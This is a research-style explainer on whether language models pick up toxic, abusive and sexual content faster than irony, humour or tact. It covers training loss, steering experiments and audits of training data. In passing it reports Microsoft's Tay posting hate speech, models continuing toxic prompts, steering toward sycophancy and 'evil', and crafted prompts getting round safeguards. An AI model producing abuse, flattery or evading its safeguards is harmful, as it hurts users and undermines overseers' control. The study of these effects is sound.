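# Why language models reproduce toxic, abusive and sexual content more readily than subtler human traits

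## What the claim says and how a language model learns from human text

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large models that learned to write from trillions of words, mostly written by people, in books, news, encyclopedias, computer code and forum arguments. A common complaint is that the models pick up the worst of this material most readily, learning insults, slurs and pornography at once but humour, tact and individual character late or not at all.

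Anyone can see that "Only an idiot would believe that" is toxic without knowing what the argument was about. A bedroom scene in plain anatomical words is just as recognisable as sexual content out of context. But when a dinner guest looks at a badly burnt roast and tells the cook, "You really shouldn't have," the words are an ordinary thank-you, and only a reader who knows about the roast can see the joke.

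The usual example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that, as the Allen Institute for AI recalls, was posting hate speech on Twitter within 24 hours of its launch. The best-known research on the toxic half of the claim is *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which showed that models could produce toxic text even from innocuous openings. It did not compare toxicity with wit or tact. That comparison is more common in essays. In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer offer a reason to expect a difference. They argue that models "see humankind at our cruelest" because people are nastier online than face to face, and online fights leave a permanent written record even when they are resolved by an unrecorded phone call. They add that chatbots' replies do not imitate this aggression. Their argument concerns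 which human behaviour gets written down, not whether a model learns insults faster than jokes from the same text.

### Prediction, sampling and the stages of training

A language model learns from human text through next-token prediction, the task of predicting the next token (a word or part of one). For example, "So, I'm starting to think he's full of" could continue with "himself", "surprises" or a vulgarity. The model gives every candidate a probability, and the training program then compares those probabilities with the token that the human author actually wrote. GeekWire reported that several models regularly produce toxic text when they complete an opening like this one.

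The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. Over a text of tokens x₁, x₂, and so on, the total is

L = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the author wrote "himself" and the model had given that word a probability of 0.30, the penalty is about 1.2. If the probability was 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to lower the penalty.

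Suppose that 40 of every 100 writers who began a sentence this way finished it with the vulgar word. A model would then get the lowest average penalty by giving that word a probability of 0.40. The formula doesn't treat rude, sexual or funny words differently from any others, so a perfect predictor would predict each kind at the rate people use it. If models do favour crude material, the cause must lie in the text, in the imperfect way real models learn, or in what people do with the models afterwards.

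To write, the program samples a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same opening can lead to different continuations. Most users of a model also exclude unlikely tokens from the draw. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen figure, 0.9 in their case. Because the other tokens can't be drawn, the frequencies in the output can differ from those in the training text even when the model has learned them perfectly.

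Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of this learning. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give unusually complete figures because they published their data along with the model. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued with 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finished with 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text, so it continues a forum argument or a condolence letter in the same style.

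Subtle traits also matter for predicting text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting the next post in a web discussion means simulating the people in it, including their writing styles and personality traits. A model that misses one poster's sarcasm will predict that poster's next line badly and be penalized for the error in training.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. The Olmo developers used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. These steps took about 9 days for their larger model, compared with about 47 for everything before them. Marks and colleagues describe how developers reward helpful and thoughtful replies at this stage and penalise harmful ones. A chatbot's good behaviour is therefore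 weak evidence about what its base model learned. The stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so a recent base model may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of texts. A company might use its own customer-service chats, and a malicious user might use a file of insults.

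### Toxic, abusive and sexual content

Toxic content is text that is rude, demeaning, hateful or threatening enough to drive people out of a conversation. The idea comes from Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its public description, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave. The definition is now used well beyond the service. For instance, *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives AI models nearly the same definition and has them label comments.

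Whether a comment drives people away depends partly on who reads it. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there, so toxic posts evidently keep some people reading. The paper also separates toxicity from hate speech, which attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Toxic text becomes abusive when its author aims it at a person or group, as in "you are garbage" rather than the merely rude "this thread is garbage".

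A toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1 that an automatic classifier gives a text. Researchers commonly interpret it as the probability that people would call the text toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, interprets a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven in ten readers would call the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute that the scores support this interpretation. Much of the research used scores from Perspective API, which will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

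Sexual content, meaning sexually explicit text or images, needs separate treatment from toxicity, and Perspective API scores "sexually explicit" as a separate attribute. Much sexual writing is wanted. An adult novelist who asks a chatbot for a love scene and gets one is not harmed, but showing the same scene to a child, or to someone who asked for help with a tax form, is a serious failure. Sexual text about a real person who never agreed to it can harm that person even if every reader enjoys it. Some sexual material, especially material involving children, is illegal in many countries regardless of who asks for it.

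Whether sexual content is harmful depends on consent, age and setting, and a classifier given only the words has no information about any of them. A count of explicit passages in a model's output therefore measures how often the model writes about sex, not how often it causes harm. A model that refused every request for sexual content would also fail some of its users.

### Subtler traits, and what it takes to reproduce one

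Subtler traits, such as irony, tact, warmth, dry humour and a stable individual personality, are features of human writing that show only in context or across many words. The amount of text needed ranges from a sentence or two of background, as in the burnt roast example, to perhaps a hundred pages for a personality.

One good joke does not settle whether a model can reproduce dry humour, since the model may have copied the joke whole or hit on it by luck. A fair standard is that the trait turns up where a person would show it, about as often as a person would show it, and holds over many replies, and that judges who do not know the author cannot pick out the machine. Schneier and Palmer give a case that falls short. Told "I hate Beth!", ChatGPT answered that the feeling was completely valid, offered to listen, and asked what was going on. Each phrase is warm, but the whole is far longer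 than anything a friend would say across a table. (ChatGPT has been through post-training, so the case does not reveal what a base model would have written.)

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, turned the blind-judge standard into a measurement. They had models write one-sentence replies in the manner of real social media users, including 250 people on Twitter with 20 replies each, then trained a classifier to tell the models' replies from human ones. Accuracy near 50%, the level of chance, would mean the imitation succeeded. This test is a poor measure of tact, because a model with perfect tact would still fail if it used the wrong hashtags. Their separate comparisons of particular features, such as emotional tone, are therefore important.

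Toxic content and subtler human traits overlap more than the complaint suggests. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) classes sarcasm and condescension as implicit toxicity, which is harder to detect than slurs and open insults. Humour can also be crude. In *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025), automatic humour scores for model-written jokes generally rose as the jokes became more toxic.

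The claim compares open nastiness with understated charm, which differ in openness as well as nastiness. "Thank you so much, you're wonderful!" is as open as an insult. If models reproduce gushing as readily as abuse, and fail to reproduce condescension as often as dry wit, then the difference is explained by openness, not nastiness.

### Three readings of the claim

"More readily" can mean that models produce more toxic or sexual content than their training text contains (amplification), that they learn it sooner or from fewer examples than subtler traits (easier learning), or that it is easier to bring out of them (easier elicitation). Evidence for one of these may not support another.

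Amplification means that a feature is more frequent in a model's output than in its training text. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, defines a ratio that can measure this, the rate of a feature in the model's output divided by its rate in the training text. If 8 in every 1,000 sentences of the training text are toxic and 16 in every 1,000 of the model's are, the ratio is 2. When the model writes without a prompt and the same classifier labels both texts, a ratio clearly above 1 would support the claim of amplification, and a ratio of 1 or less would refute it.

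Mahapatra measured punctuation and phrasing in the output of 13 language models. On average, the models used semicolons at about 3% of the rate in human text and the phrase "delve into" at about 37 times the rate. Because even these features vary so much, a doubled rate of insults would not show that models reproduce insults more readily than irony or warmth unless those were measured too.

The choice of baseline also matters. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early assistant model, human raters judged "relative toxicity", meaning how much more toxic an output is than one would expect given the input. A toxic reply to a toxic post can be no worse than expected and can still push the model's overall rate of toxicity above that of its training text.

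Researchers can't test whether a language model needs less training to learn toxic content than subtler traits by measuring how often the finished model produces each, because a model might learn insults early and still end up producing them exactly as often as people do. The natural test uses copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining, which Ettinger and colleagues released for Olmo 3. The hypothesis would gain support if convincing insults appeared after a few billion tokens and convincing irony only after hundreds of billions. If the two appeared together, or irony came first, that would count against it. A researcher could also train one copy of a model on toxic examples and another on an equal number of ironic ones, then compare their progress, although "equal" is hard to define when a slur fits in one word and a personality does not.

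If "more readily" means easier to elicit, it can be measured by the user's effort, such as the length of the prompt, the number of attempts or the number of fine-tuning examples. On this reading, the claim holds if the same effort produces convincing abuse more often than convincing tact or dry humour. Post-training complicates the test because developers have trained the assistant to be warmer and less insulting. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) notes that carefully crafted prompts can often get round those safeguards. Results from a chatbot therefore reflect the strength of its safeguards as well as what the model learned in pretraining.

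*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that when DeepMind's model Gopher wrote without a prompt, its toxicity was low, slightly below that of its training text, and larger versions were no more toxic than small ones. This result contradicts the claim that models amplify the toxicity of their training text. The researchers also tested Gopher with prompts, sampling 25 continuations for each of a tenth of the 100,000 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts. More toxic openings led to more toxic continuations, and this relationship was stronger in larger models. *GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on another large model, also found that the toxicity of continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

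Gopher wrote little toxic text unprompted, but a toxic opening was enough to make it produce some. This is consistent with the claim that toxic text is easier to elicit than subtler traits, but testing the comparison requires the same experiment with tactful or deadpan openings. If Gopher continued those just as faithfully, its toxicity would be one case of a general tendency to match the prompt.

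## What learning theory predicts about crude and subtle traits

Training penalises a wrong guess equally whether the missed word was rude or kind, but a model learns a pattern much sooner if it occurs often and is visible in a short stretch of text. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that language models reproduce crude traits more readily than subtle ones. Many insults are short, fixed and recognisable in any context, whereas a dry remark depends on what came before it and rarely takes the same form twice.

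### Why short, frequent patterns come first

Training lowers the loss, which is the average over a text of the penalty −ln p for each token. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, each gets 1/50,000, and the loss is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Suppose that a pattern applies f times in every million tokens, and that knowing it raises the probability of the right token from q to p. Learning the pattern then cuts the total penalty over those million tokens by

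f × ln(p/q)

Suppose "shut up" occurs 100 times per million tokens, and learning the phrase makes a model's probability for "up" after "shut" ten times higher. That reduces the loss by about 2.3 nats (ln 10) per occurrence, or 230 nats per million tokens. Suppose also that one kind of ironic thank-you occurs once per million tokens, and that recognising it doubles the probability of a single later word. That reduces the loss by about 0.7 nats (ln 2) per million tokens. Learning "shut up" therefore reduces the loss over 300 times as much, so it has a far stronger effect on the early training steps.

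The same calculation favours "thank you", "of course" and "I'm sorry", which are just as fixed as "shut up" and probably more common in most writing. Slurs are rare in most collections of text, so a model should learn "please" well before it learns any slur. The argument therefore favours stock phrases over unusual ones, whether they are polite or rude.

Patterns that combine several words are also slower to learn for a reason unrelated to frequency. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a simplified transformer, the type of layered network behind most current language models. In its two-layer version, the second layer can link a missing word to each of the other words separately, but linking it to a combination of two words takes both layers. The second layer receives the words directly and can start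 learning at once. The first layer changes at a rate proportional to its output multiplied by a weight in the second layer. Both start near zero, so their product is tiny and the first layer barely changes until the second layer's weight has grown.

The researchers then trained a three-layer version on artificial sequences whose patterns linked four tokens at a time. The loss fell in steps, levelling off first at the best value possible using pairs of tokens, then at the best value for triples, before approaching the value for the full pattern. The burnt-roast joke also depends on a combination, since neither the roast nor "You really shouldn't have" is ironic alone.

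### Evidence from models saved during training

Real language models show the same order. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and published copies from throughout training. The team generated two kinds of nonsense text. In the first, tokens were drawn at random, each as often as it appears in Pythia's training text. In the second, each token depended only on the one before it. A model that has learned only these statistics should predict the nonsense well, but a model that has also learned grammar should do worse, because it gives more probability to tokens that would form sentences.

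The loss on both kinds of nonsense reached its low point between about 64 and 256 training steps, with the single-token kind bottoming out first, and then rose until about step 1,000. At roughly 2 million tokens per step, the low points fall within about the first half-billion tokens. (The loss later fell again, apparently because the models had learned to pick up the statistics of a sequence while reading it.)

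Rende and colleagues tested longer patterns using "clones", artificial versions of a text collection that keep only the patterns linking up to a chosen number of tokens. They trained an ordinary transformer on Wikipedia articles and measured its loss on several clones of those articles during training. The losses on all the clones stayed close together for about the first 20 passes through the articles. After about 60 passes, the model stopped improving on the clones with only simple patterns but kept improving on the one with complex patterns. This model learned by filling in missing words rather than predicting the next one, but the team also reports that simple patterns are learned before complex ones in models trained on next-token prediction.

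Grammar follows a similar course. Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) gave models 67 grammar tests at many points in training, each with 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*. Models with different random starting values learned grammar in nearly the same order. They first relied on nearby words, largely ignoring word order, and became sensitive to sentence structure later. Early in training, a model might well associate "idiot" with other hostile words but be unable to tell an insult from a newspaper's report of one.

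*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), the largest of these studies, covers 1,418 saved models of three different designs. It compares the probability each model gave a word with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. Early in training, these three explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. Word frequency explained the most at first, and the longer sequences explained the most later. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences justified.

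The words with inflated probabilities in that last result are common ones, while slurs and most explicit terms are rare. A pull towards common words should, if anything, lower the probability of a slur in the few places where a person would write it, so the result isn't a reason to expect too many crude words. The study can't settle the matter, because the researchers kept only sentences that a classifier gave a probability of 0.1 or less of being toxic.

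### How often a concept must occur

Learning to predict a word is different from forming a clear internal representation of a concept. A model turns each token it processes into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a particular direction in these numbers, called a feature direction, so that moving the activations that way strengthens the concept.

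Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how much training text a model needs to form such a tidy representation. They studied factual relations, such as that between countries and capitals, and looked for a single simple transformation that maps "France" to "Paris" and also works for other countries. They tested it by editing the model's activations and checking whether the prediction changed as intended, for instance from Miles Davis playing the trumpet to playing the guitar. They also counted how often the paired names occurred together in the training text, which for one model meant searching about 2 trillion tokens.

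The edits worked almost perfectly once the paired terms in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the much smaller OLMo-1B. Whether those examples came early or late in training made no difference. Across relations, the correlation between frequency and the success of the edits was 0.82.

Merullo and colleagues left other kinds of concept to future work, so applying their thresholds to insults or irony is a guess. If the thresholds did apply, they would affect when a model learns a trait more than whether it does. A trait found once per million tokens would reach 1,000 examples after a billion tokens, and one found once per 100 million tokens would need 100 billion. Recent base models train on trillions of tokens, enough for both.

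Still, examples of wit are harder to count than mentions of a country's capital. Every mention of France's capital repeats the words "France" and "Paris", while two dry remarks may have no words in common, so a model probably learns less from 1,000 dry remarks than from 1,000 repetitions of a fact. Models also store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, and a rare concept may not get a direction that is free of overlap with others.

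However, a model that lacks a direction for a trait may still be able to produce it. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, although the edits worked only 44% of the time and the names had occurred together only about 21 times on average. A model might similarly write passable irony without a clear direction for it.

### Working out who is writing

To predict a text well, a model also has to work out what kind of person wrote it, as Marks and colleagues argued about web discussions. Someone who has just used a slur is likelier to use another, so a model that has picked up on the first will predict the next few lines better. Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should shift the odds:

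new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence from one kind of author ÷ its probability from the other kind)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 authors is abusive, and that abusive authors are 100 times as likely as others to use a certain slur. Each independent use then multiplies the odds that the author is abusive by 100. One use raises the probability from 0.1% to about 9%, and a second raises it to about 91%.

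Now suppose that each mark of dry wit, such as a flat understatement or a compliment that is slightly too brief, is 1.1 times as likely to appear in a witty author's prose as in another author's. After n marks, the odds that the author is witty have risen by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. That factor reaches 100 when n is ln 100 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 48. A model could therefore need several pages of a witty author's prose to get as much evidence of wit as one word gives it of abuse.

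The gap depends heavily on the chosen figures. If a witty author were 1.5 times as likely as other authors to produce each mark of wit, about 11 marks would be enough. If the marks tend to appear together, each adds less evidence than the formula implies, and the model needs more of them. Slurs also appear in histories, novels and court reports, so they are weaker evidence of an abusive author than they would seem from forum posts alone.

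A label can identify a subtle trait as quickly as a crude one. For example, Oscar Wilde's name in a byline identifies a witty author in two words. Gehman and colleagues tested a model called CTRL, which takes a label for the kind of text it should write. With the Wikipedia label, CTRL's most toxic outputs scored significantly lower for toxicity than those of the other models they tested, and the prompt didn't need pages of encyclopedic prose. But wit is still harder to reproduce than abuse once a model has identified the author, because the model has to write something funny, whereas a single word can be enough to continue in an abusive author's style.

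This argument supports the idea that abuse is easier to bring out of a model than wit. It fits Gopher's tendency to continue toxic prompts with toxic text, because one crude word in a prompt is strong evidence about the author. But it doesn't cover all abuse. "People like you always have an excuse" contains no word that is hostile on its own, and a patronising explanation can be polite in every sentence. A model has to recognise this sort of contempt from many weak signs, as it does with dry wit. Gushing praise, however, is as easy to identify as a slur. The theory's predictions therefore depend on how openly a trait is expressed and have little to do with whether it is nasty.

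### Timing rudeness against humour

None of the studies of word statistics compared an abusive trait with a subtle one, and their results don't show when a model learns either. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that developers can forecast a model's overall loss fairly well before training it, but that forecasting biases and safety-relevant behaviour remains a challenge. They also cite work showing that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden gains in particular skills. Researchers have to test for traits such as rudeness and humour to find out when a model learns them.

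In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. They chose four traits: evil, impoliteness, humor and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). For each trait, they had the model continue two descriptions of a character called Alex, one with the trait and one with its opposite. A second AI model scored the continuations from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept those that were coherent and clearly showed the intended character. They then subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other to get a feature direction for the trait.

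They then tried steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations while it writes. They sampled 10 steered continuations of each of 20 neutral openings and measured how much the trait score rose.

| Trait | Rise at 12.6 billion tokens | Rise at 29.4 billion tokens | Rise at the end of base training (6.1 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impolite | 16.9 | 11.8 | 38.1 |
| Sycophantic | 12.1 | 17.5 | 16.2 |
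| Evil | 9.7 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| Humorous | no direction found | 2.0 | 5.3 |

The model could be steered towards rudeness, flattery and malice about 0.2% of the way through training. A direction for humour first appeared at 21 billion tokens, and its effect was then indistinguishable from zero. In sample outputs from that stage, the model steered towards rudeness had a character complain that someone hadn't "a single clue", while the model steered towards humour explained that the internet began with a well-known troll named Squid. The humour output scored 38.5 out of 100.

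This is evidence that a model can acquire rudeness before humour. The sizes of the effects are harder to compare, because the researchers steered less strongly for humour (0.3 against 0.5 on their scale) and at a different layer, to keep the text coherent. The late appearance of humour is more convincing. At 12.6 billion tokens the model could write coherent continuations about a humorous Alex, but none were funny enough to build a direction from. This happened before any steering, so the settings can't have caused it. The scoring model was also somewhat less reliable on humour. Human judges agreed with it about 86% of the time, against 93% to 97% on evil and impoliteness.

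Sycophancy appeared as early as rudeness did, which counts against the view that models learn the worst human traits first. Sycophancy isn't crude, and recognising it requires some idea of what the other person wants to hear. But the sycophantic Alex was openly and enthusiastically agreeable, so the result fits the idea that open traits come before understated ones. Rudeness doesn't fit the single-word argument perfectly either, because the researchers defined impoliteness as dismissive, condescending or brusque behaviour and required no particular vocabulary. Still, the early rude outputs included "dumb" and "stupid", so marked words may partly explain why rudeness appeared early.

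Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil comes early because it is "shallow and ubiquitous online", while humour requires a grasp of context that the model is still acquiring. That is plausible, but they did not count how often either trait occurs in the training text, so it remains unclear whether evil comes early because it is frequent or because it is simple.

The gap between the traits varied across models and stages of training. In Apertus-8B, another open model, humour responded better to steering than it did in Olmo 3. The earliest available copy of Apertus had already been trained on 210 billion tokens, far too many to show which trait came first. In Olmo 3 itself, the order reversed after the first stage of post-training, which trained the model on example answers. Steering then raised humour by 23.3 points and impoliteness by only 2.5, but impoliteness was ahead again by the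 end of post-training.

The experiment did not test sexual content, tact or a stable personality. It also measured what a model writes when researchers push it, which may differ from what it would write unprompted.

### From order of learning to frequency of output

Even if models learn insults before irony, that wouldn't mean they produce more insults than people do. The loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match people's, so overestimating or underestimating the probability of an insult would raise it.

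Even a badly undertrained model need not produce slurs more often than its training text does. If a model has learned only how frequent each word is, and slurs make up 5 in every million tokens of its training text, they will also make up 5 in every million tokens of its output. They would turn up where they don't belong, such as in recipes and condolence letters, but the amplification ratio would be exactly 1. The same model would produce almost no dry wit, because it couldn't form sentences. Learning crude words first therefore makes wit scarcer and puts insults in the wrong places, but it doesn't make insults more frequent than in the training text.

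A reader could mistake a loss of subtle traits for an increase in toxicity. Suppose people write eight toxic and eight witty passages in every thousand, and a half-trained model writes eight toxic passages but only one witty one. The model will seem unusually toxic, and the reader would have to count both traits in the human and model text to see that the toxic rate hadn't changed. Nucleus sampling can even push the toxic rate below that of the training text, because it often excludes rare slurs.

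Models should produce more wit as they improve. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models moved further away from simple word frequencies as training went on, and wit depends on the longer patterns that those frequencies miss. The probability a model assigns to toxic text depends instead on what its developers put in the training text. Researchers can change it by varying that text, as *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) did with the share of posts from the forum 4chan. To predict how often an ordinary model will write insults or sexual material, researchers have to start with how much of each its training text contains.

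## What counts of the training text show

Toxic and sexual text usually makes up a few percent or less of what language models train on, but the figure depends heavily on how researchers count. In OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web pages, Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of documents were toxic, while *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports 16.5%.

### The first audits

The lower figure dates from 2020, when Gehman and colleagues counted a document as toxic if Perspective API gave it a score of 0.5 or more. OpenWebText imitates WebText, the collection OpenAI built to train its early model GPT-2. Both consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team also scored WebText and found that 4.3% of its documents were toxic, twice the rate in OpenWebText.

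OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities, but the list had gaps. Users of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump supporters that Reddit later quarantined (put behind restricted access), had shared at least 40,000 of WebText's documents. Users of r/WhiteRights, which Reddit banned, had shared at least 4,000. These are minimums because the team could trace only the documents that also appeared in OpenWebText.

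Documents from banned or quarantined communities were considerably more toxic than the rest of OpenWebText. Unreliable news sites had a higher proportion of toxic documents than reliable ones (the correlation between reliability and toxicity was −0.35). So some of the toxic text in GPT-2's training data came from news articles.

The researchers judged 100 of the documents by hand and agreed with the classifier on toxicity in 88% of pairwise comparisons. They warned that such classifiers rely on swearwords and slurs, and overestimate toxicity in African American English and in harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". The 2.1% figure therefore includes some harmless text and misses some politely worded contempt.

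Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, studied Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that supplies most of the training text for many models. They sampled 1% of the files in one snapshot, about 5.8 million pages, and ran three hate-speech detectors on them. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.2% of the pages, an older kind of classifier flagged 4.0%, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.4%. For sexual content they used only a list of words taken from adult websites, which matched 2.4% of pages at least once and 0.7% at least ten times.

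The three hate-speech totals are similar, but the detectors flagged different content. The word list picked up racial slurs, while the older classifier also caught debates about racial supremacy. Many of the pages the neural network flagged were pornography describing violence against particular ethnic groups, so the counts of hateful and sexual pages overlap.

In *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's researchers scored the toxicity of passages of up to 100 tokens from Gopher's training text, sampling each source in proportion to its use in training. The median score was 0.07, and 95% of passages scored 0.3 or less. These scores are a better baseline for measuring amplification than a count of whole documents, because a model's output also usually comes in short passages.

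### Why the percentages differ

The measured share of toxic text can be several times higher when documents are counted instead of sentences. If 0.5% of sentences are toxic, they fall at random, and one is enough to make a document toxic, then about 18% of 40-sentence documents will be toxic (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). Image captions will tend to give lower rates than web pages because they are shorter, with a median of about 10 tokens in one large collection, compared with 634 for web pages in OpenWebText.

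Counting documents can also understate how much toxic text a model is trained on. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi collection whose developers set aside documents their classifier scored as highly toxic. These documents made up 0.6% of the collection's documents but 1.7% of its tokens, because they were nearly three times as long as the others. The share of tokens matters more because training penalises a model for each token it predicts badly.

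The percentage also depends on the cut-off. Luccioni and Viviano counted a page as hateful only if it contained at least three terms from their list, which gave the 6.4%. A minimum of one term would have given 17.8%, and a minimum of ten would have given 1.2%.

Detector errors inflate the count when the content is rare. If 0.3% of pages are hateful, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pages, it will flag about 1.2% of all pages. That is four times the true rate, and most of the flagged pages will be harmless. A detector can do this on the open web even if it scores very well on a test with equal numbers of hateful and harmless pages.

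### How filters work and what they miss

Developers try to remove much of this material before training, most simply with a list of forbidden words. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Google's researchers used dictionaries of toxic keywords and lists of banned sites to build C4, a widely used collection drawn from Common Crawl. A word list misses contempt such as "People like you always have an excuse". It can also remove an article on suicide prevention for using "self-harm".

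A looser rule makes fewer errors of the second kind but lets more swearing through. The developers of ELMOD, a small German-first model, removed a document only if profanity made up too large a share of its words. *From Data to Device* (2026) explains that this kept documents with only isolated swearwords. A long, otherwise polite article containing one slur would pass.

Site lists take less computation because a program can reject a page by its address without reading it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed pages whose addresses contained banned words or parts of words. This works well for pornography sites with obvious names, but it misses explicit stories on general blogging sites and abusive comments under newspaper articles.

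Dolma, an earlier open collection of 3 trillion tokens, excludes 26,123 Reddit communities, including any in which more than 10% of posts were tagged "not safe for work". It also omits individual posts that users marked as adult. Both rules depend on people labelling their posts, so they can miss abusive posts, which don't require such a label.

Classifiers can score the text itself. Dolma's developers trained two on a public set of labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsafe material, and deleted any sentence that scored above a threshold. *Dolma* (2024) reports that a threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, while a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29% and 35%. Small test models generally did better with the stricter filter. The developers still chose the higher threshold because the lower one would have left too little text, and they accepted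 that more hateful and sexual material would remain.

If a hostile post contains one slur, a filter that deletes sentences rather than whole pages may remove the slur but leave the contempt in the rest of the post.

Some developers rank pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia. They train a model on Wikipedia and measure how well it predicts each page, assuming that well-written prose is easier to predict. Luccioni and Viviano sorted their sample into thirds this way. Pages with at least ten sexual terms made up 0.08% of the most Wikipedia-like third and 1.98% of the least. But their neural detector flagged almost the same proportion of these two thirds as hateful, 5.8% and 5.7%. Pornographic pages tend to be badly written or full of search terms, whereas a racist essay can be well written.

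### What remains after filtering

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) give the best recent comparison of filtered and unfiltered text. They sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered collection, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them. They told it to distinguish pages that promote harm from "topical" pages, such as news reports and health advice, that discuss it neutrally.

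| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Promotion of self-harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All harmful categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Neutral discussion of these subjects | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The totals also include instructions for crime and ideological harm, such as health disinformation, so they cover much more than rude or hateful text. This is why FineWeb's total is nearly as high as the unfiltered web's. FineWeb has less than half the share of sexual pages, but a higher share of pages promoting self-harm, a category that includes extreme dieting.

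Percentages understate how many sexual pages the filters removed, because the filters removed many other pages too. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents and kept 15.1% after filtering for language, length, repetition and banned addresses. If a pipeline keeps 15% of all pages and the sexual share drops from 2.2% to 0.9%, about 6% of the original sexual pages are left. The sexual material that remains is also often less explicit. Mendu and colleagues found that it was mostly explicit pornography in Common Crawl, while about half of it in the filtered datasets C4 and FineWeb was subtler, such as racy descriptions of people.

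The measured share of hateful pages rose slightly after filtering, from 0.2% to 0.3%. The rise could be an error, since GPT-4o had found only 61% of the hateful pages in an expert-labelled test set. It could also be real, because the filters removed many shopping pages and so left proportionally more news and commentary. In either case, filtering reduced the share of sexual pages far more than the share of hateful ones.

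Mendu and colleagues' hate figures are about twenty times lower than Luccioni and Viviano's for the same archive. The two studies used different snapshots, but much of the gap probably comes from how they define hate. Luccioni and Viviano's method can count a newspaper report of a racist attack as hateful if it contains enough listed terms, while Mendu and colleagues would count it as topical. By their labels, FineWeb has more than ten neutral pages about hate and violence for every page that promotes them. A good deal of the hateful language in FineWeb would therefore reach a model through quotations and reports.

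Developers of smaller collections have published similar rates for other languages. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that, after other filters, a Portuguese collection had 2.9 million highly toxic documents set aside and 372 million kept. That is about 0.8%, close to the 0.6% for Hindi. Documents with moderate toxicity scores stayed in both collections.

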